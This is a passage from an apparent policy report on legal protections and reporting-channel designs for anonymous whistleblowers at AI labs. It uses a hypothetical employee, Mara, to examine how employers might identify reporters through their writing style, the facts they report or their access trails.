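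Enforcement differs more. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce SB 315, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 confirms that the law doesn't give individuals a new right to sue. But McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* notes that SB 315 also amends the general Illinois Whistleblower Act, which allows employees to sue. An employee who suffers retaliation would probably have to rely on that older law.

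### The federal bill

The U.S. Congress has not yet passed a whistleblower law for AI companies. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the Senate, and it went to committee on 15 May 2025. It was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The defence bill was still in dispute in mid-November, over a different part of it (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

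The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors across the country. It would protect them when they tell regulators, members of Congress or their own managers about a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Someone who won a retaliation case could get their job back and double their lost pay, with interest. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, praise most of this but object to a phrase that seems to protect reports of danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond". An employer could then defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial.

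They also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum would be $5 million, 500 times California's limit. Their summary of suggested changes doesn't include a ban on identifying people who report anonymously.

### Securities law

The SEC's whistleblower programme is the clearest federal route for reporting anonymously. An employee can submit a tip without giving her name, but she must do so through a lawyer if she wants to qualify for an award. The award can be 10% to 30% of the money collected in a case with penalties above $1 million. The lawyer has to check her identity, and she must tell the SEC who she is before it pays her. The law also forbids the SEC to disclose information that "could reasonably be expected to reveal" her identity, with exceptions such as when it must show evidence to a defendant.

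The programme covers violations of securities law, not dangerous AI. Mara's report would qualify only if the shortened test also misled investors, for example because the company had told them it tests every model for ten days.

SEC Rule 21F-17 bans impeding someone from contacting the agency about a possible violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

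A duty to ask for consent would make anonymity impossible, because employees would have to identify themselves before reporting. It is less clear whether searching for an anonymous reporter counts as impeding. A company would take a considerable legal risk if it announced such a search to scare staff away from the SEC, but if it searched quietly after the report had arrived, it could argue that it had impeded nobody.

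A federal appeals court has treated exposing a whistleblower as retaliation. Anthony Menendez, an accountant at the oil services company Halliburton, reported his concerns confidentially to the SEC and to the board's audit committee. When the SEC opened an inquiry, the company guessed that he was behind it and named him in an email to his colleagues, who began to avoid him. In *Halliburton v. Administrative Review Board* (2014), the court upheld a $30,000 award to him under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate fraud, because revealing his name was harmful enough to count as retaliation.

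Halliburton identified Menendez without software, because the subject of the inquiry matched a complaint he had already made internally. The company was held liable for telling his colleagues, not for working out who he was. If it had not shared its guess, he would have had to show some other harm.

### Europe's confidentiality duty

EU Directive 2019/1937 sets minimum standards that each member state must write into national law. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the directive has applied to reports of violations of that act since 2 August 2026. If Mara worked in her company's Paris office, she would be protected when reporting violations of the AI Act or conduct that defeats the purpose of its rules, so she could still be protected even if the company showed that the shortened test was technically legal. The directive also covers contractors, former staff, job applicants, and colleagues or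 relatives who could suffer because of the report.

Article 6 of the directive lets each country decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. But someone who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection as someone who gave their name. To qualify, they must have had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true and covered by the directive, and must have reported through an accepted route.

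The confidentiality duty in Article 16 goes further than anything in SB 53. Without the reporter's explicit consent, nobody may disclose her identity, or any information from which somebody could "directly or indirectly" deduce it, to anyone except the authorised staff who handle reports. An exception covers disclosures that the law requires in official investigations or court cases, but the reporter should normally get a warning and a written explanation first.

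When the EU adopted the directive in 2019, the obvious examples of identifying information were job titles and meeting dates. Now the wording of the report itself arguably counts too. If a court accepts this reading, a compliance officer who forwards Mara's unedited memo to her manager may breach Article 16 even after deleting her name. The argument is weaker for a whistleblower with no public writing, unless the recipient can compare the memo with her emails, as Mara's manager can.

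Article 16 restricts disclosure by people who handle reports, but it does not expressly ban trying to identify an anonymous reporter. The authorised staff could run the memo through a model without disclosing the result. And if Mara's manager first reads her words in a newspaper, no one has passed on a confidential report.

Article 23 of the directive requires penalties for retaliating against whistleblowers, hindering reports and breaching confidentiality, but it lets each country set the amounts. Italy's 2023 decree sets fines of €10,000 to €50,000. These are small for a large AI company, although the directive also entitles the whistleblower to compensation.

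### Searching staff messages

Data protection law may restrict a search for an author more than whistleblower law does. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis to process its employees' messages. It must use no more personal data than its purpose requires, and it usually can't reuse data for an incompatible purpose. If a company stored chat messages so that its 800 employees could work together, it would have trouble justifying a profile of everyone's writing style to find one critic. Checking who opened a leaked file is easier to defend because it affects fewer people and reveals less about them.

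The European Court of Human Rights has set similar limits. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer read a worker's chat messages and dismissed him for using a work account for personal conversations. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy because Romanian judges had not checked whether the company had warned him about the extent of the monitoring, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

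Secret searches can still be lawful. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket because the manager reasonably suspected serious theft. A lab would no doubt compare a leak of trade secrets to theft. That comparison is much weaker if the document is a complaint to a regulator and contains only the secrets the regulator needs.

The GDPR can also help an employee find out about a search, because it entitles her to a copy of her personal data, including a model's note that she probably wrote the memo. The employer can withhold some material to protect other people's rights, and national laws add exceptions, but the employer must respond to her request. Fines for breaching the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Californians have a weaker right to their data under the state's consumer privacy law, which has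 fully covered employees since 2023.

### The United Kingdom

British law protects workers, including many agency staff, who disclose information that they reasonably believe shows a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to even one person's health or safety. They must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. The Employment Rights Act 1996 forbids employers to dismiss or mistreat them for it, and any contract term that bars such a disclosure is void.

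The act contains no general right to report anonymously and no general ban on identifying a whistleblower. When British regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays for trying to identify one, they relied on rules of conduct for senior bankers, which don't apply to the chief executive of an AI company.

### Newspapers and public posts

Whistleblowers in the United States have much less protection when they speak publicly. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent, and New York's section 740 covers only reports to supervisors and public bodies. The federal bill has the same gap. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that protection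 should depend on the warning rather than on who hears it.

Telling a journalist can also weaken the protection for another report. Suppose Mara sends the same memo to California's Attorney General and to a newspaper. If the company fires her, it can claim that it would have fired her for leaking to the press even if she had never contacted the Attorney General. It would have to prove this convincingly, but the leak gives it a reason that section 1107.1 doesn't prohibit.

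The European directive protects Mara when she goes public if she first reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She can also go straight to the public if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities would probably not deal with the problem. British law has similar but stricter rules. Among other conditions, the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances, and the worker must not make it for personal gain.

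American law also protects anonymous speakers by making it difficult to unmask them through the courts. In *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), a former company executive wanted Yahoo to reveal who had insulted her on a financial message board. A California appeals court refused because she had not produced enough evidence that the posts were libellous. California's shield law limits courts' power to punish journalists who refuse to name a source.

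These protections work only when someone has to get the name from Yahoo or the journalist. A company that uses a language model to identify the writer of an anonymous post needs no subpoena, so no judge decides whether its reason is good enough. Mara's posts as tidewater would keep their constitutional protection, but it would not stop a company from trying to identify her this way.

### Proving what the employer knew

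An employer can only retaliate against Mara for a report if it knows or suspects that she made it. Federal rules require a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint to show that the employer "knew or suspected" that the employee had reported. Section 1107.1 doesn't mention knowledge, but it forbids retaliation "for disclosing", and Mara's report can hardly have contributed to a decision by people who neither knew nor suspected that she made it.

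Someone who signs a complaint can use an email to prove that her employer knew she wrote it, but an anonymous reporter has no such record. To sue for retaliation, Mara must reveal that she wrote the memo and then show that the company had already guessed. If a manager used a language model to identify her and told nobody, the only evidence may be a log of that manager's queries.

This suggests that a silent search could leave an anonymous reporter with almost no protection. That is only partly right, because a court can infer from the circumstances that her employer suspected her. The strength of that inference depends mainly on what the employer did to her. In the invented example below, there is a 20% chance that the company suspects Mara before anything happens to her.

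| What happens to Mara | How likely if the company suspects her | How likely if it doesn't | Probability that it suspected her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal within a month of the memo | 30% | 0.5% | 94% |
| She misses out on a good project | 60% | 40% | 27% |

Courts don't calculate like this, but the pattern should hold. A sudden dismissal is so rare that its timing is strong evidence, at least until the company offers another explanation. People miss out on projects all the time, so missing one wouldn't by itself persuade a court that the company more likely than not suspected her. A silent search is therefore most dangerous when the employer bases small, ordinary-looking decisions on it.

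Proving that the employer knew about the whistleblowing isn't always enough either. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. She had objected openly, so the company knew about it. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

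A company can also separate the person who finds the author from the person who punishes her. The security team identifies Mara, her director starts to criticise her work, and a personnel manager who has never heard of the memo dismisses her for poor performance. The UK Supreme Court dealt with a similar arrangement in *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019). An employee reported suspected rule-breaking to her manager, who then invented performance problems, and a colleague who believed him dismissed her. The court treated her report as the real reason for the dismissal. But she didn't have to prove that the manager knew about the report, because she had made it to him.

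In an American lawsuit, Mara could demand the company's internal records, including prompts, access logs and messages between security staff. She would first need enough facts to keep the judge from dismissing the case, and the company might have deleted the records by then. If her contract sends disputes to private arbitration, she may get far fewer documents. Luskin notes that SB 53 permits such contracts, while the federal bill would void them. For an anonymous reporter, this difference may matter as much as the size of the damages.

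Another solution is to shift the burden of proof to the employer. Gitau and colleagues suggest presuming retaliation if an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a report. The employer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that it didn't know who had reported, or avoid it by waiting until day 91. The EU directive is stronger because it has no such deadline. Once Mara proves that she made a report and suffered some harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had good grounds. In the case in the table's second row, her company would have to explain why it gave the project to somebody else.

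These laws may not protect a colleague whom the employer wrongly suspects. Section 1107.1 bans retaliation against an employee "for disclosing" information, and the colleague disclosed nothing. Section 1102.5, the older California law, also covers an employer that acts because it "believes" an employee disclosed something, but it applies only to reports of illegal conduct. The EU directive protects colleagues connected with a reporter, which might include someone the employer mistook for the reporter, but its presumption of retaliation helps only people who made a report. A colleague who loses a promotion because a model misidentified them as the writer would have to prove what the employer believed.

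## How do existing reporting channels handle a reporter's words?

The law mostly leaves companies and agencies to decide who reads a report and in what form. Each new reader of Mara's 600-word memo might recognise her as the writer, or could ask a language model to identify her, so a channel that hides her name but copies the memo to 20 people protects her less than it seems to.

### What the labs have published

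OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page one in January 2026. Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published any whistleblowing policy by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

Some of these companies described their unpublished policies in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The table combines their answers with the published policies, codes of conduct and the institute's grades.

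| Company | Policy | Who oversees reports | Can it question an anonymous reporter? | Ban on trying to identify reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published | Compliance team | Yes | None in the main policy |
| Anthropic | Published in part | Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | AIWI mentions none |
| Google DeepMind | Not published | Board or audit committee, compliance or legal staff, personnel staff | Yes | Not published |
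| Meta | Not published | Its code of conduct lists several channels | Yes | Not published |
| xAI | Not published | Compliance or legal staff | Unclear | Not published |

All five companies accept anonymous reports, but xAI told the institute that its policy didn't specify any technical measures to protect the reporter's identity. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI said the policy applied only to its own employees. xAI's June 2026 safety framework (xAI, 2026) lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company learns of serious incidents.

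Meta's code of conduct refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the Future of Life Institute (2025) couldn't find a public copy. Google DeepMind counted its parent company's public code of conduct as a published policy, but the institute listed Google DeepMind as having no public-facing policy.

Microsoft isn't in the table because neither the institute nor AIWI included it in their comparisons. Microsoft's safety framework, quoted earlier, gives staff the option to remain anonymous.

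### From the web form to the last reader

Suppose Mara's lab has copied OpenAI's policy word for word. She types her memo into the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports in writing or by voice. The Compliance team manages the line and can send her questions through it. In the policy, OpenAI (2026) assures anonymous reporters that "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". Metadata here means information about the submission, such as the network address it came from, but the team still has the full text of her memo.

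The next steps depend on how the team classifies the memo. If it alleges misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge it within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest and assigns it to an investigation team. The investigation team is typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security, and it often works with personnel staff. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people and reports the findings to a manager.

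OpenAI's security staff also reportedly use a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. No public account describes them using it on a hotline report. But the policy lists media leaks as misconduct, so if a newspaper published the same facts Mara had reported, one department could be handling her complaint while looking for the newspaper's source.

If the team treats the memo as an AI safety concern, it reviews the memo with "relevant subject matter experts". It may then pass the concern to senior leadership, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. The policy describes this as a way to inform decisions, not as a formal investigation.

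The experts are probably the most dangerous readers for Mara. An engineer who understands endurance tests may have read her test reports for years, while a compliance officer may never have read anything else by her. The engineer could also be one of the six people who knew about the shortened test. The policy describes a conflict-of-interest check for misconduct cases but not for safety cases. AIWI found it unclear whether the experts come from inside the company. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI said its whistleblowing staff could consult internal AI experts, with procedures to shield details of the case "where necessary". So an expert might see only part of the memo, but the policy doesn't guarantee this.

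OpenAI's policy generally limits information to people with a strict need to know, but doesn't specify whether they receive the original text or a summary. In an appendix, OpenAI gives EU staff a firmer promise that only authorised personnel will receive information that could reveal a reporter's identity, unless the reporter consents or the law requires disclosure. If a memo's wording counts as such information, EU staff have a protection that staff in San Francisco lack.

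Anthropic's published process involves fewer people, at least at first. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that an anonymous report goes through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This executive oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president.

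In December 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder of the company. A senior scientist can judge a technical complaint quickly, but is also more likely than an outside lawyer to recognise a fellow researcher's way of arguing. The published policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and unpublished policies cover everything else.

### Quarterly copies

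California's SB 53 requires a company to share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, so more people read them. The text on FindLaw doesn't specify whether they must see reports verbatim or in summary. A cautious company lawyer might prefer to circulate the full text so that nobody could accuse the company of watering down a warning.

In an invented example, two compliance officers read Mara's memo, then three experts, then 14 officers and directors. Suppose each reader independently has a 5% chance of recognising her from her prose. If all 19 read the original, the chance that at least one recognises her is about 62%. If the compliance officers summarise it for the others, only they see her prose, and the chance falls to about 10%. The other 17 might still recognise her from the facts in the summary.

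The exception for accused officers and directors wouldn't stop the company from showing the memo to Mara's manager, who is neither.

In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to be large enough to have these duties, according to LawAI, though more labs probably qualify by now. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy doesn't commit the company to quarterly sharing or monthly updates. The company may do both anyway, but its staff can't tell from the policy what its directors will read.

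### Monthly updates invite more text

The company has to send SB 53's monthly updates to someone whose name it doesn't know, so it needs a two-way link, such as an online inbox that the reporter opens with a password. Investigators can use the same link to ask questions. The answers make an anonymous report far more useful, but each one gives investigators more of the reporter's writing.

Suppose the investigation lasts six months and Mara answers one question a month in 150 words. By the end, she has written 1,500 words instead of 600. In the Federalist example, a missing "upon" in a text of that length would favour Madison by about 70 to 1 instead of 5.5 to 1.

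The questions can also draw out facts that the memo left out. An investigator may reasonably ask how Mara knows that the memory fault appears after day seven. If she answers, "I ran the May test," she identifies herself, much as some of the scientists in Anthropic's interviews did in their follow-up answers.

Mara doesn't have to answer, because the law requires only the company to write. But OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague, so her silence could end the case. Short factual answers, without opinions or an account of how she found out, would reveal the least about her.

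Mara's words may also stay on file for years. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California’s TFAIA*, a guide for lawyers, advises AI developers to document complaints and keep detailed logs, which become critical evidence if somebody alleges retaliation. Such records could help Mara in court, but a company that keeps her memo can also use each new language model to try to identify her as its writer. The Future of Life Institute (2025) graded eight companies on whether they had clear rules for how long they keep reports and when they delete them, and gave all eight a zero.

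### Regulators' channels

The EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable general-purpose models under the AI Act, has had an online whistleblower tool since November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, encrypts them and lets the office ask reporters questions without learning who they are. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if they can't find an American channel with enough expertise.

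Officials at the AI Office read what the reporter wrote, but they don't have to show it to the company. They can ask Mara's lab for records of every endurance test since January without quoting her memo or revealing that it exists. A broad request like this also hides which test she complained about. If the case ends in a fine, though, the company may demand to see the evidence against it.

A reporter's choice of language affects what each reader can learn about her. If Mara writes in Danish and an official translates the report into English, later readers see little of her English style. But if someone at the lab finds out that the report was in Danish, and only four employees speak it, they can narrow the search to those four, which is far more than they could have learned from her style.

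California's hotline takes phone calls. When Mara calls, an official takes notes, and unless someone records the call, later readers see the official's wording instead of hers. This is an advantage over a web form, but an official who doesn't understand AI may get a technical complaint wrong. Transformer reported that the Attorney General's office planned to hire an AI expert.

LawAI explains that the hotline's staff must refer calls to the government authority that deals with the problem. It isn't obvious which authority deals with problems involving a frontier AI model, so the notes from a call may pass through several offices before anyone can judge them.

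### Newsrooms and encryption

Many newsrooms receive documents through SecureDrop, free software maintained by the nonprofit Freedom of the Press Foundation. A source connects through Tor, a network that passes traffic through several computers so that none of them has both the user's address and the site's. SecureDrop gives the source a random codename instead of asking for an email address. It encrypts the message, and a journalist decrypts it on a computer that stays offline. The source logs back in with the codename to read any reply.

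These steps make it very hard for anyone to learn that Mara contacted the newspaper, but they don't change the wording of her memo. The journalist sees "frankly daft" exactly as she typed it. The encryption in the EU's tool and OpenAI's promise about metadata also leave a reporter's wording unchanged. Encryption protects a message from people who intercept it, but a legitimate recipient can still try to identify the writer from the text.

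After the journalist decrypts the memo, editors and the newspaper's lawyers may read it too. The journalist usually asks the company to comment before publication. If the email to the press office quotes two of Mara's sentences, her employer has a sample of her writing before the public does. The Intercept made a similar mistake when it gave the National Security Agency a copy of Reality Winner's document. A question in the journalist's own words, such as "Did you shorten the endurance test?", still reveals the facts but doesn't give the company any of her writing.

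Any recipient can also leak the text by accident through an AI tool. An official or journalist who pastes Mara's memo into a hosted chatbot for a summary sends her original wording to the AI company that runs it, which may be the employer she wanted to keep the memo from.

### Support organisations

Some insiders want advice before they decide whether to report. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets them put questions to independent experts anonymously, on a secure platform. AIWI and the insider choose the experts together. The insider is supposed to ask about the concern without revealing confidential information. For example, Mara might ask whether three days is long enough to detect slow memory faults, without naming her lab or the model.

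A general question like this can be very short and contains few facts that could identify Mara. The main risk is that the experts belong to the same small field as the people asking, so one who has reviewed her papers might recognise her argument. If she helps choose the experts, she can avoid those who know her work.

AIWI can also connect insiders with lawyers who work for free, and it recommends seeing one before reporting anything serious internally. A lawyer can rewrite Mara's report and ask her the awkward questions in private, so that only the lawyer, who has a professional duty of confidentiality, reads Mara's own wording.

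### Do lab staff know and trust their channels?

The evidence on this is thin. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a call for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that a large share of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed, including contractors, didn't know of or understand their company's whistleblowing system. The research also suggested that staff suspected a report would achieve nothing or that the channel might be a trap. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or when, though the page still lists Anthropic's policy as unpublished, which suggests the research is from before December 2025. People who talk to a whistleblower support group are also probably more distrustful than their colleagues.

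One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when somebody took training on the internal whistleblowing process. If that is right, an employee could become a suspect just by learning how the channel works. Staff can avoid this by reading public guides such as *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), which summarises the Californian and European rules for lab staff, including the whistleblower protections.

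Awareness of whistleblower rights should have improved in California since January 2026. SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights. Developers can do this without singling anyone out, for example by displaying a notice at work or by sending every covered employee a written notice each year that they must acknowledge.

Employees may hesitate to tell their company anything after reading Jasmine Wang's account of her dismissal, whether she or OpenAI is right. Wang was one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. According to Koch and two co-authors, she said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still access because of a company IT error, and had reported this within minutes. OpenAI maintains that the three mishandled sensitive information. Koch also helps run AIWI, which campaigns for stronger protections.

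Figures from American financial regulation give staff another reason for caution. AIWI reports that about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, while 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC had documented involved people who did so. The comparison is very rough because the 75% covers only successful cases, but if both figures described the same group, retaliation would be about six times as common among people who reported internally first. A simple explanation for at least part of the gap is that a company can't retaliate against someone for reporting if it doesn't know they reported.

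### How outsiders grade the policies

The most detailed grading is the Future of Life Institute's from November 2025. It scored eight companies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, and these are the scores for the five in the earlier table:

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous two-way reporting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Protection of the reporter's identity | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
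| Channel run by an outside provider | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Investigation process | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The companies score well on receiving reports but badly on what happens afterwards. Some scores are already out of date. Anthropic's policy, published a month later, shows that it uses an outside provider, and OpenAI now aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two days, where it previously scored zero.

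The scores also depend heavily on what companies wrote about themselves. OpenAI got full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, although the note it added to its survey answer mentioned only government agencies. Google DeepMind claimed to acknowledge reports within seven days but got a zero for this.

None of the 29 criteria covers who reads a reporter's original wording, or whether a company may analyse it to identify the writer. A company could therefore get full marks for anonymous reporting and still run every report through a language model.

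The Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 and the judgement of seven experts. For governance and accountability, it gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. These grades cover company structure as well as whistleblowing. The index found Meta's policy reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement" and other suppression of dissent. Mara could learn more about a channel from how her company treated the last person who used it than from its policy's score, but she would hear of few such cases if the channel were anonymous and well run.

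## Which designs would keep internal dissent safe?

Mara's employer can trace an unsigned memo to her through her writing style, the facts she reports, or her access trail, meaning the records she leaves when she opens files or contacts a reporting channel. A safer design makes at least one of these less useful or reduces the employer's motive to look for her, but it usually also makes the memo's claims harder to investigate.

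| Design | Status | What it weakens | Cost to the investigation | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured form | Partly in use | Style | Misses problems its designers didn't foresee | The facts |
| Outsider who rewrites the report | In use in aviation | Style and some facts | Takes time and loses detail | The outsider has the original |
| Letter with unnamed signers | In use | Style and access trail | Carries no specific evidence | The organisers know the names |
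| Escrow that waits for matching reports | In use with human matching; encrypted matching is a prototype | The will to single out one person | Some reports never find a match | Exposure after release |
| Anonymous proof of employment | Prototype | Access trail | The recipient has no named witness | Style and facts |
| Ban on identifying reporters, with audited searches | Rare | The will to search | Slows legitimate leak inquiries | Searches outside the logged systems |
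| Short retention of messages | Varies by company | Style and facts | Deletes evidence of wrongdoing too | Documents and public writing |
| Model refusals | In use | The will to search | None | Other models and other ways of asking |

### Forms without sentences

The simplest way to hide Mara's writing style is to give her a form that doesn't let her write sentences. She could use drop-down lists to choose the kind of problem ("shortened or skipped safety test"), the month, the model and the records that would confirm it. Any colleague who reported the same event would submit almost the same form.

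Psst, a nonprofit that gives free legal help to insiders in technology and government, uses a partial version of this. People who deposit a report in its online safe can tag it with the organisation, the department and the type of concern. But they also write a detailed description, so whoever opens the deposit still sees their prose.

A form can't fully replace that description. In the most useful sentence of her memo, Mara writes that one memory fault appears only after the seventh day, and a form probably wouldn't have a box for that. The facts entered on a form can also still identify the writer. If the lab shortened only one test in May, ticking "shortened test" and "May" points to the same six people as the memo did.

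Some multiple-choice questions are more likely to identify a whistleblower than free text is. If a form asks "How do you know?" and offers the options "I took part", "I saw a document" and "a colleague told me", the answer could rule out half of the suspects. It would be safer to ask which records an investigator should request.

### An outsider who rewrites the report

An independent recipient can take Mara's full account and pass on only what the investigation needs. American aviation has worked this way for 50 years. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report unsafe events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that could penalise them. NASA's analysts screen each report, remove identifying details and share the result with the industry.

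NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than 2 million reports since 1976. When the total was 1.4 million, NASA stated that the system had never revealed a reporter's identity. The FAA pays for the system and gives limited immunity to people who file reports.

The protection doesn't cover reports of crimes or accidents. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, NASA doesn't remove identifying details before it refers crime reports to the Justice Department and accident reports to the accident investigators, with copies to the FAA. A reporting system for AI labs with a similar exception would leave people unprotected when they reported the most serious events.

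Anonymity is also easier in aviation because there are far more reports. Two million reports in 50 years is about 110 a day, and many crews could have written about a near miss at a busy airport. There are only a few frontier labs, so even a heavily edited account of a shortened endurance test may fit just one of them.

Mara might start by talking to the recipient, who would take notes and write a new account from them. She would then review the account to correct errors and point out anything that identifies her. Only this account would go to the regulator. Starting from notes is safer than editing her sentences, because rewording them keeps their content. In *ECHO* (2026), a test on anonymous peer reviews, AI paraphrasing removed more than half of the identifying information in the style but almost none of it in the content.

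*Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) describes a semi-automated tool for editing whistleblowers' reports. Software can suggest what to cut, but someone who understands the complaint still has to decide which facts an investigator needs. Whoever receives Mara's report must know enough about AI to make that decision, and must be someone her employer can't pressure, because they will have her original words and probably her name.

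### When the investigation gives her away

A perfect summary won't protect Mara if the investigation itself reveals that somebody complained, as the SEC's inquiry did at Halliburton.

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, treat this as a mathematical problem. Their attacker is the organisation under audit, which sees when the auditor selects it and tries to work out who reported. They want a guarantee called $(0,\delta)$-differential privacy. It means that one report can change the probability of any set $S$ of audit decisions by at most $\delta$:

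$$\left|P(\text{decisions in } S \mid \text{report})-P(\text{decisions in } S \mid \text{no report})\right|\le\delta$$

Suppose a regulator has a 10% chance of auditing Mara's lab in any quarter when nobody has complained, and $\delta$ is 0.05. Her report can raise that chance to 15% at most. The lab learns very little from an audit about whether she reported, but at least 85% of the time, no audit follows her report that quarter.

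Richter and Kusner prove that the standard method, which adds randomness to the choice of whom to audit, must approach uniform random auditing. Reports then hardly affect who gets audited, so there is little reason to collect them.

Because there are so few frontier labs, a regulator could avoid much of this trade-off by auditing all of them every quarter, so that no lab could infer from a visit that someone had complained. The auditors could look most closely at whatever Mara had reported, as long as they requested the same records from every lab. This would cost more, and the regulator would need the power to demand those records.

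### Letters with unnamed signers

An open letter hides a person in a group. A few people draft the text, the organisers check that each signer works where they claim to, and the public list shows a name or an entry such as "Anonymous, OpenAI". Signers write nothing, so the text exposes only the drafters' style.

About half of the signers of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter were anonymous, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). The letter promised that signatures were verified and that signers could remain anonymous (Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military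 AI limits*, 2026).

A much larger statement followed in July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development. A copy of the signer list from the day before, in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signers. Of these, 267 (nearly a quarter) were anonymous, even though Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter by name. Because those leaders signed, the letter is poor evidence of how safe it is to disagree with one's employer.

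An anonymous signer who adds a comment gives up some of this protection. On that list, five of the 267 anonymous signers left a comment, compared with 65 of the 867 named ones. Each anonymous comment appears beside the writer's employer, so a searcher gets a writing sample and a much smaller pool of possible writers. Organisers could avoid this by accepting comments only from named signers.

The organisers may also hold a list of everyone who signed, and a thief or a court order could expose them all at once. A more basic limit is that letters suit disagreements about policy, which hundreds of people can share, but hundreds of people can't vouch for the length of Heron's endurance test if only six of them know about it.

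Some people would sign a petition under their own names if they didn't have to go first. *SeCritMass* (2024) describes a system that checks that each person is entitled to sign, then collects signatures in secret. It reveals the signers together once their number reaches a set threshold. If the petition falls short, nobody learns who signed it.

### Escrows that wait for a second report

An allegation escrow holds a report until others arrive about the same person or problem. Psst's safe, which opened in January 2025, works like this:

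1. Mara writes her account on a personal device and adds the tags.
2. She chooses whether to send it to Psst's lawyers at once, keep it sealed until there is a match, or store it privately with a date stamp.
3. If she chooses to wait, the lawyers compare her tags with those on other deposits.
4. If the tags match, a lawyer decrypts the reports to check that they concern the same problem.
5. The lawyer contacts each person separately to discuss their legal options.

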